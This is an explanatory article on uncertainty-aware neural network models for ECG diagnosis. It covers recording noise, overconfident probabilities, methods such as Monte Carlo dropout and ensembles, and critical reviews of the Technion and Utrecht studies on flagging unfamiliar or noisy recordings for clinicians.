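# Uncertainty-aware ECG models in cardiology: flagging noisy recordings and unfamiliar inputs before clinical use

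## ECG recordings, diagnostic models and the meaning of uncertainty

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Clinicians use it to diagnose rhythm disturbances, heart attacks and many other conditions, and most modern ECG machines print a provisional computer interpretation beside the trace. That interpretation increasingly comes from a neural network, a program that learns from many labelled recordings. A typical network returns a diagnosis for any signal, even if the signal is too noisy to read or the patient's condition never appeared in the training data.

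Uncertainty-aware models return an uncertainty score with each diagnosis, which should be higher when the diagnosis is less reliable. If the score exceeds a chosen limit, the software can withhold the diagnosis and leave the decision to a clinician, which the literature calls deferring. Clinicians have asked developers for this kind of warning. Its value depends on whether the score is higher for recordings that the model gets wrong.

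### What an ECG shows

Each heartbeat appears on the ECG as a series of waves. The P wave appears when the atria, the upper chambers, activate. The much larger QRS complex appears when the ventricles, which pump blood out of the heart, activate, and the T wave appears as they recover electrically. In atrial fibrillation (AF), a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the QRS complexes come at uneven intervals and the P waves disappear. Other diagnoses depend on the shape of the waves, and assessing shape requires a cleaner recording than assessing rhythm.

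A lead is a voltage measured between two points on the body, or between one electrode and the average of several, that gives one view of the heart's electrical activity. The standard 12-lead ECG derives twelve leads from ten electrodes while the patient lies still, usually for ten seconds. It gives the most detail, but an irregular rhythm that comes and goes may well be absent during those ten seconds.

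Longer recordings use fewer leads. The Holter monitor, a portable recorder, typically uses two or three. *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (Ikeda, Ashihara and colleagues, 2025) recommends wearing one for no more than 48 hours because of the burden on the patient. Adhesive patches record a single lead for up to 14 days. Handheld devices usually record a single lead for about 30 seconds, when the patient feels symptoms or at set times of day. Bedside monitors in hospitals record a few leads continuously, including while the patient is being washed or turned. A single lead captures the heart's activity from only one angle, so it can miss a disease that is visible from another.

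### How recordings go wrong

Noise is any part of the signal that does not come from the heart. Breathing and body movement make the whole trace drift slowly up and down. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization, Denoising* places this baseline drift between 0.05 and 1 hertz (cycles per second), at the bottom of the 0.05 to 45 hertz range used in clinical monitoring. A filter can remove much of this drift. Mains interference at 50 or 60 hertz is also fairly easy to filter. Noise from muscle activity is harder to remove because its fast, irregular voltages overlap with the ECG and can hide the P waves. Movement of an electrode against the skin can produce deflections that resemble heartbeats.

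An ECG recording can become noisy when an electrode comes off. *A study of the clinical usefulness of the eMEMO®*, which evaluates a patch recorder, cites earlier work in which detached or poorly attached electrodes were the most common cause of artifacts on hospital monitors. Of the study's own 294 patients, 290 had noise in 5% or less of the recording. In the other four, the patch had largely peeled away.

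A misplaced electrode can hide or imitate a heart attack even when the trace looks clean. *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording* (Rjoob, Bond and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that staff misplace electrodes in 40% to 60% of recordings, most often by putting the first two chest electrodes too high. Rjoob and colleagues showed 11 physicians 30 recordings, half of them with those two electrodes two rib spaces too high. The physicians classified 60% correctly on average, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network trained for the task reached 93% accuracy, but this fell to 74.7% when the electrodes were only one space too high.

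Electrode placement may also affect diagnostic software. Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, tested a commercial ECG machine that grades, on four levels, the probability that a person in normal rhythm has already had episodes of AF. They recorded 30 people under twelve conditions. Moving the chest electrodes up one rib space changed the grade by two or three levels in five people, and moving them down did so in seven. Deep breathing, hand gripping and mains interference had no comparable effect. However, repeating the recording after about 15 minutes, with the electrodes in their standard positions, also changed the grade by two or three levels in four people. With 30 participants, the difference between four and seven is weak evidence that placement affects the grade. The changes on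 repeat recording are at least as troubling, and the machine's four-level output does not show how likely a grade is to change.

### From a recording to a probability

To a neural network, a recording is a grid of numbers. A ten-second, 12-lead ECG with 500 samples per second contains 60,000 of them. Successive layers of the network combine neighbouring values into features such as slopes, wave shapes and intervals. During training, the developers' software adjusts millions of internal weights until the final layer gives high scores to the diagnoses that cardiologists assigned. The last step turns these raw scores into probabilities. For a network that must choose one diagnosis from a list, the usual formula is the softmax:

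$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{f_{c'}}}$$

Here $f_c$ is the raw score for diagnosis $c$, and the sum runs over every diagnosis on the list. The probabilities add up to one for any input and depend only on the differences between scores. If a network gives three diagnoses scores of 6, 3 and 3, the first receives a probability of 91%. Scores of −6, −9 and −9 also give the first a probability of 91%, even though the recording matched none of the three diagnoses well.

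A classifier can give a confident answer even when its input is meaningless. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the underlying premise as the closed set assumption, meaning that developers train the model as if no classes existed beyond those in the data. A network trained on cats and dogs therefore classifies every image as one or the other. Training also doesn't ensure sensible behavior on inputs far from the training examples, so the network may assign pure noise to one diagnosis with high confidence.

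Some ECG models avoid a forced choice between diagnoses by computing a separate probability for each one, so all of them can be low at once. But Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* that a classifier with a fixed set of outputs cannot explicitly identify a disease missing from that set, even on a clean recording. The unfamiliar disease may share enough features with a familiar one to raise the familiar disease's probability.

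Still, the ordinary probability carries some information, since a diagnosis at 55% is more doubtful than one at 97%. Standard networks can therefore express uncertainty, though they are often overconfident. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of 53 papers on ECGs and similar recordings, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) found a common misconception that these networks cannot express uncertainty at all. They argue that any more elaborate method should have to beat the ordinary probability as a baseline.

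### Three kinds of unsuitable input

In the most obvious case, noise has destroyed the information in the signal. A cardiologist could not read the trace either, so a new recording is needed. But whether a recording is readable depends on what it is used for. The Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database, a public collection of recordings from daily life, has three grades: clear wave shapes, reliable QRS complexes with less detail, and signals unfit for analysis. A recording of the middle grade may be good enough to measure an irregular rhythm but useless for judging the shape of a T wave. A filter that does not account for the intended diagnosis will therefore reject too many recordings for some uses or too few for others.

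An ECG signal may be excellent even when the patient has a condition that was absent from the model's training data. Repeating the recording would not solve this problem, but a cardiologist can help because the trace contains the necessary information. A signal-quality check would correctly pass the recording and so would not catch the problem.

A new device or population is harder to catch, because the change may not be visible in any single recording. Dataset shift is a systematic difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Hamada and colleagues list different ECG machines, electrode placement, the recording environment and differences between patient populations among its causes. For example, a model might correctly give a recording an 80% probability of AF in a clinic where half the patients have AF. In a screening programme where 5% have it, the identical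 trace would warrant a probability of about 17% if AF looks the same in both places, but the model would still give 80%. No score based on one recording can reveal this error, because nothing about the trace is unfamiliar. Detecting it requires local data on how often AF occurs.

The literature often groups unseen conditions, new devices and new populations together as "out-of-distribution" inputs. Testing a detector on one of these gives little evidence of how it will perform on the others. For example, a detector that recognises an unfamiliar disease may fail to flag recordings from a new hospital or a different brand of recorder.

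### Judging a model and its uncertainty score

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. In the electrode study, physicians detected 54.5% of the recordings with misplaced electrodes (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 65.4% of the others (specificity), so they wrongly suspected about a third of the correct recordings. Both measures depend on a cut-off. For example, lowering the probability threshold at which a model reports AF raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

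The AUC measures how well a score separates positive from negative cases without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In work on uncertainty, a positive case may be a patient with the disease, a recording that the model misdiagnosed, or a recording of a condition absent from the training data. A high AUC for one of these does not imply a high AUC for another.

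A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among recordings to which it gives an 80% probability of AF, about 80% should come from patients with AF. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort recordings into bins by predicted probability, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its number of recordings. A model with a low calibration error can still be useless for triage. If 10% of recordings come from patients with AF, a model that outputs 10% for every recording is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish patients with AF from those without it.

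Developers can repair calibration after training with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant. According to de Jong and colleagues, such corrections do not improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones and do not account for unfamiliar inputs. Calibration also worsens when the data change. Valdenegro-Toro reproduced an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues in which test data became progressively more corrupted. Calibration error grew with the severity of the corruption for every method, though least for ensembles of networks. These were not ECG models, but the result matters for any application because trustworthy probabilities are most important when inputs are corrupted.

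A model that can withhold answers is also measured by its coverage, the share of recordings it answers. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 recordings. If it withholds the 200 most uncertain, and these include 60 of the errors, coverage drops to 80% and accuracy on the rest rises from 90% to 95%. Withholding 200 at random would leave accuracy at about 90%. Since any single uncertainty limit is somewhat arbitrary, de Jong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against coverage over the whole range of limits. They also describe a problem with treating uncertainty as a detector of errors. A model will sometimes guess correctly on an ECG that is too noisy to read, and the evaluation then penalises its high uncertainty score even though the score was appropriate.

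### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

The two most established ways to obtain an uncertainty score both collect several answers for one recording and measure how much they differ.

Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a common training technique in which the software switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are active once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout continues the random switching. The software runs the same recording through the network many times, each time with a different selection of units off, and obtains a slightly different probability from each run. The average serves as the diagnosis and the variation as the uncertainty score. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, found it to be the predominant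 method among 30 healthcare studies, most of them on medical images. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, but 30 runs take roughly 30 times the computation of one, which is a serious drawback on a battery-powered monitor.

For a deep ensemble, developers separately train several networks, often five, with the same design and data. Only the random starting weights and the random elements of training differ, so each network reaches a different solution that fits the training recordings about equally well. Every network then processes each new recording once, and the software averages their probabilities and measures how much they disagree. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, but five runs per recording take less computation than 30.

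Disagreement is informative because training pushes the networks to agree where examples are plentiful. Far from those examples they can disagree, but nothing guarantees that they will, and this is the weak point of both methods. When Valdenegro-Toro applied Monte Carlo dropout to a network trained on handwritten digits, some pictures of clothing received very low uncertainty, while some ordinary digits received high uncertainty. Deep ensembles seem to be the better choice under dataset shift. De Jong and colleagues cite a comparison by Xia and colleagues, covering arrhythmia detection among other medical tasks, in which ensembles were more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout and their uncertainty reflected the shift better.

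### Splitting the uncertainty

A single uncertainty score does not show why an answer is doubtful. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from properties of the recording, such as noise or ambiguity, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training data could reduce it. If software could measure the two separately, it could request a new recording when aleatoric uncertainty is high and refer the ECG to a cardiologist when epistemic uncertainty is high.

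The standard attempt uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability is. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with probability $p$, using natural logarithms,

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when $p$ is 0.5. Given $T$ probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ from an ensemble or from repeated dropout runs, with average $\bar p$, the split is

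$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probability. The aleatoric part is the average of the separate entropies, the doubt that each network expresses on its own. The epistemic part is the difference, also called mutual information, and it is zero when all the networks agree. Four pairs of networks show how the formula behaves:

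| Probabilities of AF | Average | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.993 and 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.124 | 0.116 | 0.009 |

In the first row, the two networks make fairly confident but conflicting predictions, so more than half of the total uncertainty counts as epistemic. In the second row, both predictions are uncertain. The average probability and total uncertainty are the same as in the first row, but the epistemic part is zero. A system that used only the average probability could not tell these recordings apart. The third row is the dangerous case if the patient has a disease that was absent from both networks' training data, because both make the same mistake and every uncertainty measure stays low.

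Researchers dispute whether the two parts of the split measure what their names suggest. One problem is that the total cannot exceed 0.693, so if a noisy recording gives the networks an average entropy of 0.65, at most 0.043 remains for the epistemic part, however unfamiliar the patient's condition may be. The conversion from raw scores to probabilities causes another distortion, because the same disagreement in raw scores can produce very different epistemic parts. In the fourth row, the two networks' raw scores are two units apart. If the same gap were centred on zero, the probabilities would be 0.731 and 0.269, and the epistemic part would be 0.111, about twelve times as large.

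De Jong and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together across recordings, over several datasets, methods and measures. They conclude that choosing different actions for the two kinds of uncertainty is infeasible with current methods. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) notes a theoretical objection, that the entropy measures violate axioms one would expect them to satisfy. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists rival formulas for the epistemic part. Researchers have no agreed standard for choosing among these formulas because epistemic uncertainty cannot be observed directly.

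The two categories are also harder to separate in ECGs than their definitions suggest. A nurse recording an ECG would regard both a disconnected lead and baseline drift as noise. De Jong and colleagues class the disconnected lead as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because the signal is gone, but the drift as a source of epistemic uncertainty, because a better model could learn to interpret the signal despite it. Heavier filtering before the network runs can turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty by discarding detail that a better model could have used.

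The epistemic part can still be a useful score for a particular task. De Jong and colleagues advise developers to try all three quantities and keep whichever ranks the unsuitable recordings best. In preliminary tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, the epistemic part detected unsuitable ECGs better than total uncertainty did.

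## The Technion system: four requirements from clinicians built into one model

*Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems showcased for cardiology* (Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the shortcomings of medical AI that physicians had described in review and opinion articles, whereas most research on ECG models aims at higher accuracy. The group, based at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, reduced these complaints to four needs and built one ECG model to meet them all. They present the model as a demonstration, not a system ready for deployment.

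A clinician should be able to see which part of the trace led to a diagnosis, ideally a textbook sign of that diagnosis. Each prediction should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, and the error rate on new patients should stay below a preset limit. The model should flag a condition it does not recognise and still detect any familiar condition in the same recording. Finally, it should warn clinicians to ignore both the diagnosis and the uncertainty estimate when a recording differs too much from the training data, for example because it comes from another device or population.

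Elul and colleagues treat unseen conditions and unfamiliar sources as separate problems, each with its own remedy. They acknowledge that nobody can strictly guarantee an error rate without knowing the true distribution of future data. In practice, the error limit is a target that developers check on patients the model has not seen.

### What clinicians have asked for

Elul and colleagues cite a survey of intensive care and emergency doctors to support the claim that clinicians want a model to recognise its own limits. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) is a small study based on interviews with ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from emergency medicine. All of them already knew about machine-learning tools when they were recruited. They considered two scenarios, neither of which involved reading an ECG. The intensive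 care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians imagined a triage tool that ranked an apparently well patient as high-risk.

The clinicians wanted to know where a model might fall short. The examples in the study concern missing information, such as a model that had not used part of a patient's history, and good documentation could cover much of that. Elul and colleagues ask for software that can detect its own likely failures in each recording, which is harder to provide. This is a sensible extension of what the clinicians said, but the interviews did not test it.

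The interviews give more direct support for withholding answers. Clinicians suggested that a tool could report a result only when it was very certain, and many worried that prediction tools would add to alarm fatigue. Unlike a suppressed alarm, however, an ECG without a diagnosis still leaves work for someone who has to read it, so clinicians who want fewer alarms may dislike a model that often defers to them.

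More recent studies have asked about ECG models specifically. Arends, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers, facilitators and strategies for the implementation of artificial intelligence‐based electrocardiogram interpretation*, surveyed 25 likely users in the Netherlands, including ambulance staff, cardiologists and ECG technicians, about a model for patients with chest pain. Participants agreed on four barriers. They ranked poor model performance first and the lack of an ECG quality check second, ahead of poor integration with existing work and poor presentation of results. They ranked explainability ninth among twelve factors that would help adoption.

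In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025), most of the 23 British clinicians interviewed also did not need to know how an algorithm reached its answer, provided it was accurate. They distrusted the automated readings on current machines, and several had learned to ignore them. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine labelled a trace with a serious type of heart attack that the doctor could find no sign of.

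*Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 physicians in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or almost daily. One wanted it to be clear when a physician could rely on the software's interpretation and when to read the ECG personally or consult a colleague, which is close to a request for deferral. But none of the 12 had used an AI model for ECGs in practice, and only one of the 25 Dutch participants had. These studies show what clinicians expect to want, which may change once they have to deal with the warnings.

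### How the model works

The Technion model analyses segments of 30, 60 or 90 heartbeats from one or two leads. The software aligns the beats on their tallest peak and resamples each to the same number of points. This removes differences in timing, so the software adds back the intervals between beats, which are essential for recognising an irregular rhythm. It also calculates how much of each beat's signal lies at each frequency.

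A shared network extracts features from this input, and ten separate classifiers each use them to detect whether one rhythm is present. Six of the rhythms are abnormally fast or irregular, or contain extra beats in a regular pattern. They include AF and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. Two are slow: sinus bradycardia, which is otherwise normal, and idioventricular rhythm, which starts in the ventricles. The remaining two look normal to a cardiologist, but one comes from healthy people and the other, which Elul and colleagues call latent-pathology normal rhythm, comes from patients who have an arrhythmia at other times.

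Because the ten probabilities need not add up to one, the model can report two rhythms in the same segment, or none. Monte Carlo dropout gives each classifier an average score and a spread across runs. A clinician could therefore see, for example, that the score for AF was stable while the score for ventricular tachycardia varied widely.

The classifier reports a rhythm when its average score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold $\tau$ for AF, the developers take validation segments without AF and find the score that only a chosen share $\alpha$ of them exceed:

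$$\frac{\text{number of AF-free segments scoring above } \tau}{\text{number of AF-free segments}} \le \alpha$$

With a false-positive limit of 0.01, at most ten of 1,000 AF-free segments may score above the threshold. The share of true AF segments above the same threshold is the detection power, or sensitivity, and the procedure sets no minimum for it. The spread from Monte Carlo dropout is not part of the formula. The clinician sees it as an error bar beside the score, but Elul and colleagues do not report testing whether the bar is longer when the model is wrong.

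Two further classifiers use the same features. One predicts which patient a segment came from, and training adjusts the shared network to make that prediction harder, so that the network relies less on patient-specific patterns. The other predicts which database a segment came from, but its training leaves the shared network unchanged. If the highest probability it assigns to any training database is too low for a new recording, the software flags the recording as unfamiliar and advises the clinician to disregard the result.

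The team could have trained the network to discard information about the source database as well as the patient. That would probably have helped the model on new devices and populations, but the indicator depends on that information. Elul and colleagues chose to keep the warning, partly because of the Toronto interviews.

To explain a diagnosis, the model shows how much weight it gave each part of the trace. In one AF example, it gave high weight to the places where P waves should have appeared, and a cardiologist would also cite their absence to justify the diagnosis. In another recording, it gave little weight to a lead that contained only noise. Across the test set, the weights highlighted clinically relevant waves more than Grad-CAM, a general-purpose explanation method, did. The weights help a clinician check a diagnosis, but they can also fall in plausible places when the diagnosis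 is wrong.

### Training and test data

Elul and colleagues trained the model on half the patients in three public databases, which covered normal rhythm, long recordings from patients with AF, and mixed arrhythmias. The test set contained the other half and two databases not used in training. An extended test set added two collections of single-lead recordings, bringing the total to 6,584 patients from seven databases. The researchers made the test set larger than the training set because a model in clinical use is applied to more patients than it was developed on.

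The team kept segments that were too noisy for a cardiologist to label and segments with several rhythms. Many earlier studies discarded segments with several rhythms, which makes a test easier than clinical work. But the team cut the first and last five minutes of long recordings, when staff attach or remove the electrodes. This is reasonable for a Holter recording of a day or more, but it removes some of the noise that a short recording in a clinic could contain.

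### Whether the false-positive limit held

With the false-positive limit set at 0.01, no rhythm exceeded it on the test set. Detection power varied much more. It was 0.96 for ventricular tachycardia and 0.98 for ventricular bigeminy, in which every second beat is an extra one, but only 0.56 for AF, so the model missed 44% of AF segments. Power was 0.01 for idioventricular rhythm, which had only 56 test segments.

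Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how common the condition is. Suppose 5% of 10,000 segments show AF. The model would correctly flag 280 of the 500 AF segments and wrongly flag 95 others. If only 1% showed AF, it would flag 56 correctly and 99 wrongly, so most alarms would be false. Elul and colleagues therefore also tested a limit of 0.01%, which they considered more suitable for screening large populations.

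Nine of the ten classifiers met this stricter limit. The exception was the classifier for latent-pathology normal rhythm, whose false-positive rate of 0.41 was about 4,000 times the limit. Most of its false positives must have been segments with a visible arrhythmia, chiefly AF, although Elul and colleagues attribute the high rate to confusion with the normal rhythm of healthy people. The reported precision and sensitivity imply roughly 140,000 false positives, but the model analysed only 20,823 healthy segments at this setting. In screening, mistaking a visible arrhythmia for latent pathology is a milder error, since those patients do have a rhythm disorder.

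The strength of the other nine results depends on how the team chose the validation segments. They took a random 20% of the original test set, none of it from patients used in training. They say the final test used different patients from those used to set the thresholds, but they describe randomly drawing samples, not patients. The counts suggest that some patients may have segments in both sets. For every rhythm except the rarest, 20% to 22% of the segments went into the validation set, and drawing whole patients would rarely produce such consistent shares for uncommon rhythms.

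Consecutive 60-beat segments from the same recording share 56 beats. If segments from the same patient were in both sets, many test segments would have had a near-copy among those used to set the thresholds, and similar results would be expected on both sets. Detection power for AF was almost identical, at 0.57 and 0.56. Elul and colleagues credit this stability to the separate classifiers and Monte Carlo dropout, but a test on entirely new patients would be needed to show whether they are right.

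### When no classifier gives a positive answer

When a patient has a rhythm that is not on the Technion model's list, all ten of its classifiers can return a negative result. Elul and colleagues illustrate this with a recording from a patient whose heartbeat was controlled by a pacemaker, where all ten scores stayed below their thresholds. In a second example, the model detected AF in a segment that also contained a paced rhythm.

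These examples show that the design can work, but Elul and colleagues do not report how often an unknown rhythm produces ten negative answers. The false-positive limit only partly protects against an unknown rhythm that resembles a known one, because it is an average over all validation segments without the known rhythm. A classifier could meet a 1% limit and still be wrong about most recordings of one rare condition.

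Ten negative answers are also ambiguous, since the model may have missed a rhythm it knows. Consider 1,000 segments, of which 890 show normal rhythm in healthy people, 100 show AF and 10 show a paced rhythm. At the limit of 0.01, the normal-rhythm classifier detects 80% of healthy segments and misses 178, while the AF classifier misses 44. If no other classifier gives a positive answer for these segments, and all 10 paced segments also produce ten negatives, 232 segments have no diagnosis. Only 10 of them contain an unknown rhythm, and more than three quarters come from healthy people, although Elul and colleagues interpret ten negatives as evidence that the person is not healthy.

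Noise could produce the same output. A cardiologist who reads every deferred ECG can usually tell these cases apart from the trace, but a nurse deciding whether to repeat the recording would need more help. The model has no separate output for signal quality, and the Dutch participants ranked the lack of a signal-quality check as the second most important barrier.

### What the dataset indicator recognises

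At the setting that Elul and colleagues highlight, the indicator rejected 95% of segments from databases absent from training. It kept only 40% of those from familiar databases, even though the model had learned from other patients in the same collections. Combining the indicator with the false-positive limit of 0.0001 had very different effects on different rhythms. The last column below multiplies the share analysed by the share detected among those segments:

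| Rhythm | Segments analysed | Share analysed | Detected among those analysed | Detected among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 321,451 of 545,430 | 59% | 48% | 28% |
| Ventricular bigeminy | 5,283 of 19,044 | 28% | 99% | 27% |
| Sinus bradycardia | 8,873 of 46,832 | 19% | 95% | 18% |
| Atrial bigeminy | 877 of 19,736 | 4% | 82% | 4% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 578 of 16,024 | 4% | 80% | 3% |
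| Ventricular tachycardia | 146 of 5,787 | 3% | 88% | 2% |

The model's 88% sensitivity for ventricular tachycardia applies only to the 146 segments it classified. It left the other 5,641 to a clinician. This might be acceptable for recordings that a cardiologist will review anyway, but an alarm for a dangerous rhythm would be of little use if it detected about one case in 45. Some of the difference between rhythms may reflect which databases they came from.

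The team measured the 95% rejection rate on databases that were new to the network, but it had already used segments from those databases to choose the indicator's cut-off. These segments were in the validation set because the team drew that set from the test set. The team set the cut-off in the same way as the rhythm thresholds, with segments from the unfamiliar databases in place of segments without the rhythm. A hospital that buys a different recorder next year cannot supply examples in advance, so the rejection rate for that device could be higher or lower than 95%.

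Recordings from an unfamiliar database are not necessarily unsuitable. A classifier trained to identify databases will use whatever distinguishes them, including filters, sampling equipment and the mix of patients. In a later study, *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), a model given the ECG, age and sex named the source dataset with 96.9% accuracy. Always naming the largest source would have been right 42.4% of the time. A model given only the diagnoses reached 62.5%, so differences in disease explain only part of the first model's accuracy.

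*PhysioTRACE* (2026) looks for traces of the recorder in the features of ECGFounder, a large pretrained ECG model. These features distinguished two types of recorder with an AUC of 0.959 in 8,888 ECGs, compared with 0.839 for a model that used the diagnostic target, age, sex and recording year. Hospitals used the two recorders in different periods and with different routines, so the hardware may not be the direct cause. Differences in hardware, period or routine could each trigger a dataset indicator without making the diagnosis less reliable.

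Some models work well on sources they have never seen. *uPVC-Net* (2025) describes a detector of premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the ventricles. Its developers trained it on several datasets at a time and tested it on one they had held out, with AUCs between 0.978 and 0.991. An indicator that rejected 95% of the held-out recordings because of their source would have discarded many correct answers. The detector has a narrower task than the Technion model, so its success does not mean that the Technion model would have done equally well without a filter.

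Elul and colleagues have evidence that their indicator is useful. When they ignored it, overall performance fell and the model no longer met its false-positive limits, so the rejected segments were harder on the whole. It is unclear whether the indicator can find the difficult recordings within one source or mainly excludes whole databases on which the model does worse. Comparing error rates for accepted and rejected segments from the same database would help settle this. If the rates were similar, a hospital could get much the same benefit by keeping a list of approved recorders.

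The same problem affects the model's most striking result, the detection of heart disease in traces that cardiologists had labelled normal. The model gave the label for healthy people to only three of 360,478 segments from patients with an arrhythmia. But the segments overlap, so these results are far from independent, and the model correctly identified only 70% of segments from healthy people. The healthy segments used in training also presumably came from the normal-rhythm database and the others from the two arrhythmia databases. A network could then separate the groups partly by their recorders, and nothing in the training directly discouraged it from learning which database a segment came from. To rule this out, researchers would have to record healthy people and patients on the same equipment.

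## Two hospital ECG studies comparing ways to measure uncertainty

The Technion team used Monte Carlo dropout without comparing it with other methods. Two other groups have compared several methods on 12-lead ECGs from hospitals. A group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, worked with more than half a million recordings and later tested a triage model on its own hospital's patients. A Portuguese and Italian group trained its models on Chinese ECGs and tested them on American and German ones. Ensembles did well in both comparisons, but how the other methods ranked depended on the dataset and the test.

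### Six methods on half a million ECGs

Vranken, van de Leur and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, compared six methods on 526,656 ECGs from three datasets. Two datasets, containing nearly all the recordings, came from the university hospital in Utrecht. The third was a public Chinese collection of about 7,000 recordings. The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary ensembles and a snapshot ensemble, which uses copies of one network saved at several points during training instead of training several networks. Two methods that estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty performed best.

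One of these was variational inference with Bayesian decomposition. In variational inference, training does not settle on a single value for each weight in the network. It produces an average and a spread for each weight, and the spread stays wide where the training data say little about the right value. As with Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs each ECG several times, here with a fresh random draw of weights each time. Bayesian decomposition splits the doubt in the resulting probabilities into two parts. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ and average $\bar p$, the usual formula is

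$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} (p_t-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

This is the entropy split with variance in place of entropy. If two runs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. The epistemic share is 64%, whereas the entropy formula gives 53% for the same pair. A referral threshold chosen for one measure will not work for the other.

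The other best-performing method was an ensemble of networks, each with an extra (auxiliary) output that estimates how noisy its raw scores are for a given ECG. In the usual design, the software adds random noise of that size to the raw scores before converting them into probabilities. During training, a high noise estimate softens the penalty for a wrong answer but makes right answers less certain, so it reduces the overall penalty only on ECGs that are hard to label. The noise estimate gives the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks gives the epistemic part.

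Vranken and colleagues judged the methods on ranking (whether the most uncertain ECGs were the ones the network got wrong), calibration and robustness to unfamiliar data. Modelling both kinds of uncertainty helped most. This result is compatible with the doubts about separating the two kinds, because a score that uses both can rank ECGs well even if neither part measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

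The comparison also showed that the ordinary probabilities were unreliable. In *The 12-lead surface electrocardiogram*, an editorial on the study, de Jaegere, Lumens and Bruining (2021) described the plain network as roughly 30% over- or underconfident. Overconfidence was more common on small datasets and underconfidence on large ones. Under a rule such as "refer every ECG below 80%", an overconfident network would refer too few ECGs, and an underconfident one would send physicians many that it had read correctly. A developer could not fix this with a standard correction, because the direction of the error changed with the size of the dataset.

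### Referring the uncertain ECGs to a physician

The Utrecht group then simulated a clinic in which the software refers uncertain ECGs to a physician. They gradually tightened the uncertainty limit until the network's performance on the remaining ECGs was clinically acceptable. Accuracy rose as the network referred more of its uncertain predictions, and de Jaegere and colleagues report that it also rose on a dataset the network had not seen before.

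Any score that ranks errors better than chance should produce this pattern, which concerns only the ECGs that the network keeps. Whether patients benefit depends on how well the physician reads the others. The model in the earlier example misreads 100 of 1,000 ECGs and refers 200, including 60 of its errors, so it still misreads 40 of the 800 it keeps. A physician who reads 90% of the referred ECGs correctly adds 20 errors, for a total of 60. If the physician reads only 70% correctly, the total is 100, the same as without referral. The Utrecht group has cited a meta-analysis in which non-cardiologists read 69% of ECGs correctly, so it matters a great deal who reads the referred ECGs.

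Referred ECGs are also likely to be harder than average for people to read. Vranken and colleagues found that cardiologists agreed less about the ECGs to which the network gave high uncertainty (P < 0.001). This suggests that the score reflects real ambiguity in the trace. But the reference diagnoses are least reliable for these ECGs, so part of the rise in accuracy may have come from setting aside recordings with disputed labels.

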